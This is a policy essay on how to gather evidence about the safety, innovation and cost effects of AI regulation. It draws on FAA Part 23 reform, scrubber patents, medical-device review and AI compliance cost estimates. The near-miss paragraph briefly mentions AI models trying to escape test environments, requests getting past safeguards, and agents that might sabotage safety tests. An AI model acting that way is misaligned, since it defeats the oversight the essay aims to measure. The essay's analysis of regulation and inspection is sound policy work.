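AI regulation is too new to have produced evidence on safety. California's law and the EU's power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models are both less than a year old, and Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act. California's first public summary of the critical safety incidents that developers report to the state is due in 2027.

Even several years of incident reports will be hard to interpret. A new duty to report will probably increase the number of known incidents at first, whether or not models have become more dangerous. Officials will also need to know how much people use each model and for what, because a count of problems means little without a count of uses, as with the reports of damage from unleaded fuel. The same few developers sell their models almost everywhere, so there is no obvious comparison group of similar companies that the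 laws don't cover.

The absence of an AI catastrophe is very weak evidence that the rules work. Suppose AI had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a law cut this to 2.5%. The chance of three years without a catastrophe would be 86% without the law and 93% with it, so three such years would only slightly favour the view that the law works. It would take about 115 years without a catastrophe for the evidence to favour that view by 20 to one, even if the risks stayed constant, and they would certainly change over that time.

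Regulators can learn faster from near misses. The National Academies recommended that regulators and industry collect data on events that could have led to disaster, but warned that the data may not predict major accidents well enough to be used for enforceable limits. For AI, such events include attempts by a model to escape a test environment, stolen passwords that could have given access to model weights, and dangerous requests that got past one safeguard before another stopped them. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face also counts as a near miss.

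An organization can easily collect near misses that reveal little about the risk of a major accident. The National Academies noted that preventing ordinary injuries on an oil platform may do little to prevent an explosion. When the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, company executives were on board to celebrate its seven years without a lost-time accident. An AI developer could likewise reduce embarrassing chatbot answers every year without learning anything about whether its agents would sabotage a safety test.

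Random inspections would provide better evidence without waiting for a disaster. A regulator could choose half of a group of similar AI systems at random for an unannounced test of their safeguards, then test all of them six months later with new attacks. If the inspected systems blocked more of the attacks, the inspections probably helped. Because there are so few frontier developers, the regulator would need to choose among individual products or safeguards instead of companies, and improvements might spread from one product to another. The experiment would then underestimate the benefit of inspections, because uninspected products would have improved too.

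## Evidence on innovation and cost

When the FAA announced the new Part 23 in December 2016, Administrator Michael Huerta predicted "a new era of innovation in general aviation" (AIN, *Huerta*, 2016). Innovation should be easier to observe than safety, because anyone can count new designs and measure how long their approvals take. Nearly ten years later, there are few new airplanes, and the known examples are fairly conventional.

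### New airplanes under the 2016 rule

The first was Cessna's SkyCourier, a twin-engine turboprop that carries freight or up to 19 passengers. The FAA approved it in March 2022. The second clear case is Tecnam's P-Mentor, a two-seat trainer. FAA's *Type Certificate Data Sheet No. A00067IB* (2024) shows that Tecnam applied in August 2022 and received approval 21 months later, in May 2024. However, New Zealand CAA's *Type Acceptance Report* (2022) lists the P-Mentor as a model on a European certificate that dates from 2004, so it was not a wholly new type. European authorities had also approved it before Tecnam applied to the FAA.

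A few other airplanes may have met the new rule, but an approval date after 2017 doesn't prove that one did, because the application date decides which version applies. Diamond's DA50 RG, for example, received FAA approval in 2023, more than two years after its European approval, according to Aerospace Testing International's *Diamond DA50 RG becomes FAA certified*. Those dates don't show which version it met. Europe adopted a similar performance-based code in 2017 and has also approved some trainers under it. One is Tecnam's P2008JC NG, an updated version of an existing airplane, according to AFM.aero's *Tecnam's P2008JC NG Achieves EASA CS-23 Amendment 6 Certification* (2026).

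In the decade before the rewrite, the FAA approved at least five completely new small airplanes under the old code. The table compares them with the SkyCourier. For the HondaJet and the Vision Jet, it counts time from the first flight of an airplane built to the production design, because prototypes had flown years earlier.

| Airplane | Part 23 version | First flight | FAA approval | Months between |
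|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quest Kodiak | Old | October 2004 | May 2007 | 31 |
| Embraer Phenom 100 | Old | July 2007 | December 2008 | 17 |
| Embraer Phenom 300 | Old | April 2008 | December 2009 | 20 |
| HondaJet | Old | December 2010 | December 2015 | 60 |
| Cirrus Vision Jet | Old | March 2014 | October 2016 | 31 |
| Cessna SkyCourier | New | May 2020 | March 2022 | 22 |

The SkyCourier was approved more quickly than most of these airplanes but more slowly than both Phenoms. One airplane can't show whether the rule sped up approval, especially since Cessna had decades of experience and chose an ordinary layout. The old code also allowed some unusual designs, including the Vision Jet, which has a single jet engine and a whole-airplane parachute.

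The lower count is weak evidence against the rule, because demand and financing also affect how many companies design airplanes. Some of the older projects began before the 2008 financial crisis, when investors expected a boom in very light jets. Still, the count does not support the claim that performance-based rules led to more new airplanes in their first nine years.

### Approval times and savings

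The public promises made for the rule went well beyond the FAA's forecast. In 2016 the agency forecast that the rule would save $9.9 million in certification costs over 20 years and impose $3.9 million in costs. Excluding safety benefits, the forecast net saving was $6 million, or about $300,000 a year across the industry and the agency.

Early experience was worse than the forecast. Companies and FAA staff told GAO in 2020 that approvals could take longer than under the old rules. One applicant waited two years for the FAA to fully approve its means of compliance. Staff at one office said one applicant had to produce ten times as much documentation as before, largely to show which parts of the industry standards matched which rules. Some staff and companies also checked designs against the old code in case they had missed something using the new, shorter one.

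Textron, which makes Cessna airplanes, had similar trouble with the SkyCourier. *Showing Compliance in an Amendment 64 World* (Gime and Lunds) reports that the company took just over 18 months to write its certification plan and then revised it several times, partly because engineers reread a standard and realised they needed another flight test. The freight version counted as a level 1 airplane because it carries at most one passenger, so a 19,000-pound turboprop had to meet some requirements meant for the smallest private airplanes. Sharing the standards was also awkward, because they are copyrighted and each supplier needed its own subscription.

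If ten engineers had worked on that plan full-time, at $200,000 a year each, it would have cost $3 million, nearly a third of the gross savings the FAA forecast for the whole industry over 20 years. The old code would have required a plan too, so only part of this would have been an extra cost. But a few difficult projects could easily cancel such a small forecast saving.

The FAA published a detailed guide to the process in 2022, and in March 2025 it gave GAO an analysis showing that approval times under the new rule had declined. GAO's summary gives no figures, and the comparison is with earlier projects under the same rule. If those projects were unusually slow, approvals could be much faster now and still take at least as long as they did under the old system.

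The FAA also reported that it had issued no special conditions or exemptions for airplanes under the new rule. This is a poor measure of innovation because, as Gime and Lunds noted, the details that once went into special conditions now go into the means of compliance. A better measure would be the time between an applicant's first proposal for an unusual feature and the FAA's acceptance of the evidence for it.

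Performance-based rules have brought some gains on particular features. Thompson (2018), in *Part 23 Amendment 64*, gives the example of the coloured lights on an airplane's wingtips. The old code specified their colours with numerical limits that LED lights could not meet. LEDs were better in several ways, so manufacturers needed workarounds to use them. The new rule states what the lights must achieve, and an accepted means of compliance can set suitable values for LEDs.

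### Why electric aircraft took other routes

The SkyCourier and P-Mentor burn ordinary fuel, although the reform's supporters often cited electric aircraft as a reason for it. In 2020 one company developing an electric air taxi told GAO that the new Part 23 had let it pursue certification sooner, and that it would otherwise have applied in another country first.

Most air taxis take off vertically and fly on wings, so American law classes them as "powered-lift" aircraft rather than airplanes. The FAA had planned to certify them under Part 23, with special conditions for vertical flight. In May 2022 it decided instead to treat them as a special class, with a separate set of requirements for each design. One reason was that the rules for training pilots and operating aircraft also depend on the legal category, and the rules for airplanes would not have fitted the way air taxis fly.

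The FAA published final requirements for Joby's aircraft in March 2024 and for Archer's that May. These requirements borrow heavily from the new Part 23, so the reform may have helped both companies even though their aircraft are not being certified under it. The old text assumed fuel-burning engines and would have been much harder to adapt. But the case also shows that a flexible design rule can't help much if other rules still depend on fixed categories.

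Conventional electric airplanes had a similar problem with engines. Part 23 covers the airplane, but Part 33 covers its engine and was written for engines that burn fuel, so in 2021 the FAA wrote special conditions for magniX's electric engines. European regulators approved Pipistrel's electric trainer in 2020. It reached American flight schools through a 2024 exemption from the light-sport rules, which then allowed only piston engines.

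None of these routes has been fast. *Bye eFlyer 2 Gets FAA Special Airworthiness Certificate* (Godlewski, 2026) reported in September that Bye Aerospace's electric trainer had just received the certificate it needed for flight testing, although an earlier prototype had flown in 2018. In July the FAA settled which rules would apply to Electra's hybrid-electric EL9, a stage that few companies besides Archer, Joby and Beta had reached, according to *FAA Awards Certification Basis for Electra’s ‘Ultra Short’ Hybrid-Electric Aircraft* (Daleo, 2026). Beta's vertical-lift A250 was still awaiting full certification in October, according to *FAA Grants First eVTOL Market Survey Certificate to BETA Technologies* (Comoglio, 2026). Regulation is only one cause of these delays, since batteries are heavy and several of the companies have struggled to raise money.

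### Light-sport aircraft after 2004

The American light-sport rules of 2004 gave buyers many more aircraft models to choose from. The first factory-built airplane qualified in 2005, and by the late 2010s the aviation writer Dan Johnson's list of approved models had reached about 150. Many were imports from small European companies that had already designed them under their own countries' rules for very light aircraft, so a large part of the increase did not come from new inventions.

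Sales were less impressive. In the mid-2000s the FAA expected owners to register around 10,000 light-sport aircraft within about five years, including old ultralights that needed new paperwork. In 2017 it estimated that about 2,500 factory-built light-sport aircraft were active. The shortfall is smaller than it looks, because the second figure counts only factory-built aircraft. Even so, 2,500 aircraft over 12 years is about 200 a year, a fraction of American production of ordinary piston airplanes.

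Prices also disappointed people who had hoped for a cheap new airplane. Cessna announced the Skycatcher in 2007 at $109,500 and later raised the price to about $149,000. That was still about half the price of a new four-seat Cessna 172, so simpler certification may well have saved buyers money, but how a company proves compliance has little effect on the cost of an engine, a radio or a factory. Cessna took more than 1,000 orders, delivered fewer than 200 airplanes by the end of 2013 and then abandoned the model.

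The 2008 recession also hurt sales, and the weight limit made light-sport airplanes less useful. Icon designed its A5 seaplane to resist spins, which made it too heavy for the light-sport category, so Icon needed an exemption to sell it as one. The FAA granted the exemption in 2013.

Like the accident comparisons, this case is better evidence about letting makers declare compliance themselves than about performance-based rules. It suggests cheaper approval brings more models to market, even when the requirements are fairly prescriptive.

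### New instruments in old airplanes

When the FAA finished the Part 23 rewrite, AOPA's president, Mark Baker, welcomed it but said that the industry must also modernise the existing fleet. Simpler approval has had its clearest benefits in the existing fleet.

Owners of home-built airplanes had been able to buy inexpensive electronic flight displays since the early 2000s, but owners of certified airplanes mostly could not, because approval for each model cost too much. In 2014 the FAA simplified approval of angle-of-attack indicators, which warn a pilot that the wing is close to stalling. A manufacturer could build to an industry standard and send the FAA a statement that the device met it. In 2016 the agency extended a similar approach to other optional safety equipment.

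That April the Experimental Aircraft Association, a pilots' group, got approval to install a Dynon display in several common Cessna and Piper models, and sold owners the paperwork for $100. In July, Garmin got approval to install its G5 display, which sold for just over $2,000, in more than 500 models. Autopilots for older airplanes followed in 2017 at about $5,000 to $7,000, well below the usual price of a certified autopilot.

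These approvals reached far more airplanes than a new design could. Fitting a new display to a tenth of the roughly 175,000 piston aircraft now flying would cover 17,500 aircraft, or about 20 years of production at the 2019 rate.

The first of these displays reached the market before the new Part 23 rule took effect in August 2017, so the rule was not responsible for them. They resulted from narrower decisions to require less evidence for equipment that could do little harm. The new rule probably helped later projects, and it made production of low-risk items such as carbon monoxide detectors easier to approve. By July 2020, the FAA had completed 11 supplemental type certificates under it.

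FAA staff warned GAO that the new approach could eventually make such upgrades harder. Under the old code, a company that wanted to modify an airplane could read the rules to see what the original design had to meet. Under the new code, the manufacturer may have used a private method. The FAA now summarizes the standards used for each new airplane in the airplane's data sheet, and Gime and Lunds say this summary is public. That should help, though a company may still need to repeat tests if the details are secret.

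### Sulphur, cars and medical devices

Researchers have better evidence from pollution control on how rules affect invention, because they can count patents and measure chimney emissions. The best-studied example is the scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from a power station's exhaust.

A 1979 US rule effectively required scrubbers at new coal plants by making them remove between 70% and 90% of the sulphur, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) used patents, expert interviews and the costs of operating plants to study the effect of regulation on sulphur control technology. It found that patenting rose sharply around 1970, when Congress passed a strict clean air law, and stayed high. Government research funding alone had not had the same effect. In related work, Rubin and colleagues estimated that building a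 scrubber became about 11% cheaper each time total capacity doubled.

A strict and fairly prescriptive rule prompted a lot of invention and led to better scrubbers, but it also discouraged work on an alternative. Taylor and colleagues found that patents on cleaning coal before burning it declined after 1979, because cleaner coal no longer excused a plant from installing a scrubber. This is close to what critics of prescriptive rules predict.

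In 1990 Congress added a market in which power stations received permits to emit sulphur dioxide and could sell any they didn't use. In *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (2003), the economist David Popp linked patents to the performance and costs of individual scrubbers. He found more scrubber patents before 1990 than after. The earlier inventions mostly made scrubbers cheaper to run, while the later ones made them remove more sulphur.

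The incentives explain the difference. Under the old rule, a plant that already removed 90% gained nothing by removing more. Under the new one, a plant whose coal would produce 100,000 tons of sulphur dioxide a year without controls could free 5,000 permits by raising removal from 90% to 95%. At $150 each, those permits were worth $750,000 a year. Like the old rule, a performance standard with a fixed pass mark gives a company no reason to exceed the mark.

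Markets also lowered costs, though estimates of the savings vary widely. Carlson and colleagues (2000) forecast that trading could save $700 million to $800 million a year compared with a uniform emission limit, which is itself a performance-based rule. Chan and colleagues (2018) estimated from plants' actual behaviour in 2002 that trading saved about $200 million that year. They also found that trading had moved emissions to places where they did more harm, adding over $2 billion in health damage compared with a system without trades. A flexible rule can save companies money but leave the public worse off if what it measures is a poor guide to the harm.

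Across industries, the effect of regulation on research is usually modest. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer (1997) compared American manufacturing industries over time and found that a 1% rise in pollution-control spending was associated with a rise of about 0.15% in research spending. They found little sign of an effect on patents. Some of the extra research may have gone into meeting the rules.

Medical devices are a closer match for certification, since regulators must approve a new high-risk device before it can be sold in the United States. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first device of a new kind spent 34% longer (7.2 months) in review than later ones. Technological novelty explained little of this delay. Reviews became much faster once regulators published objective guidelines on the evidence they wanted. Small companies were also less likely to introduce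 the first device of a kind, which is consistent with the cost of waiting for approval.

Stern's result is good evidence that leaving the method open encourages new products only if companies also know what evidence will satisfy the regulator. This is consistent with the SkyCourier case, and it suggests that publishing an accepted method can help innovation, provided the regulator still considers other methods promptly.

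### What AI rules cost

Evidence on the cost of AI rules consists mostly of forecasts. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up for high-risk AI. That year the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, forecast that the AI Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. It reached that figure by applying the costs of companies with no such system to much of the market. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's study objected that many companies would already have one and that most AI would not count as high-risk.

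Official forecasts also change a lot with the scope of a rule. In 2025 California's privacy agency narrowed its proposed rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and security audits, and its estimate of first-year costs fell from about $3.4 billion to $1.2 billion. In November 2025 the European Commission forecast that its wider package of changes to digital laws would save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029. Neither forecast is mainly about frontier models or measures what companies have spent.

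METR's review of AI research at Anthropic took about half of one person's working year, or roughly $265,000 at $500,000 a year per person. That excludes the time of Anthropic's own staff, which could easily cost more. A full assessment under the FRONTIER Act would also cover more subjects. The cost of California's law is even harder to isolate, because the leading developers had already written safety frameworks voluntarily.

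Companies have delayed products in Europe, but AI law was often not the main reason. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 and in the EU 81 days later. Apple held back its AI features in the EU for about five months and blamed EU competition law. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began later, so they could not have directly caused either delay, although companies may have been cautious about European regulation more broadly. In July 2025 dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act and warned that it threatened their competitiveness, but their letter is not evidence of what the law cost.

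Studies of privacy law give better support to the claim that regulation favours large companies. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found that after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, websites cut their use of outside technology companies by about 15%, and the market for those companies' services became 17% more concentrated, with Google gaining share. Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect and that the number of new ones fell by half. The law applied to companies of nearly every size, whereas frontier AI laws exempt most small developers.

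Those exemptions matter because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Suppose a safety framework, an audit and the staff to manage them cost $10 million a year. That is 0.025% of the computing budget of a company that spends $40 billion a year on computing, close to Anthropic's rate in late 2026. It is 3% of annual AI spending for a developer that has just reached the FRONTIER Act's middle tier by spending $1 billion on AI over three years. As a share of spending, the smaller developer's burden is 120 times as large, though still probably too small to threaten the company's survival.

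Delay could cost developers much more than paperwork. If a new model would earn $20 billion a year, holding it back for 30 days would postpone about $1.6 billion in revenue, less whatever customers spent on the old model in the meantime. A delay also lets rivals catch up. Developers therefore have a strong reason to resist any review before release, and regulators have a reason to do most of their review while the model is still in training.

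Regulators could replace much of this guesswork by recording four dates for each model: when the developer finished it, when assessors got access, when they gave their opinion and when the model went on sale. They should also record hours spent on compliance separately from safety work the developer would have done anyway. With those records, they could tell within a year or two whether assessments were delaying releases and whether smaller developers waited longer.
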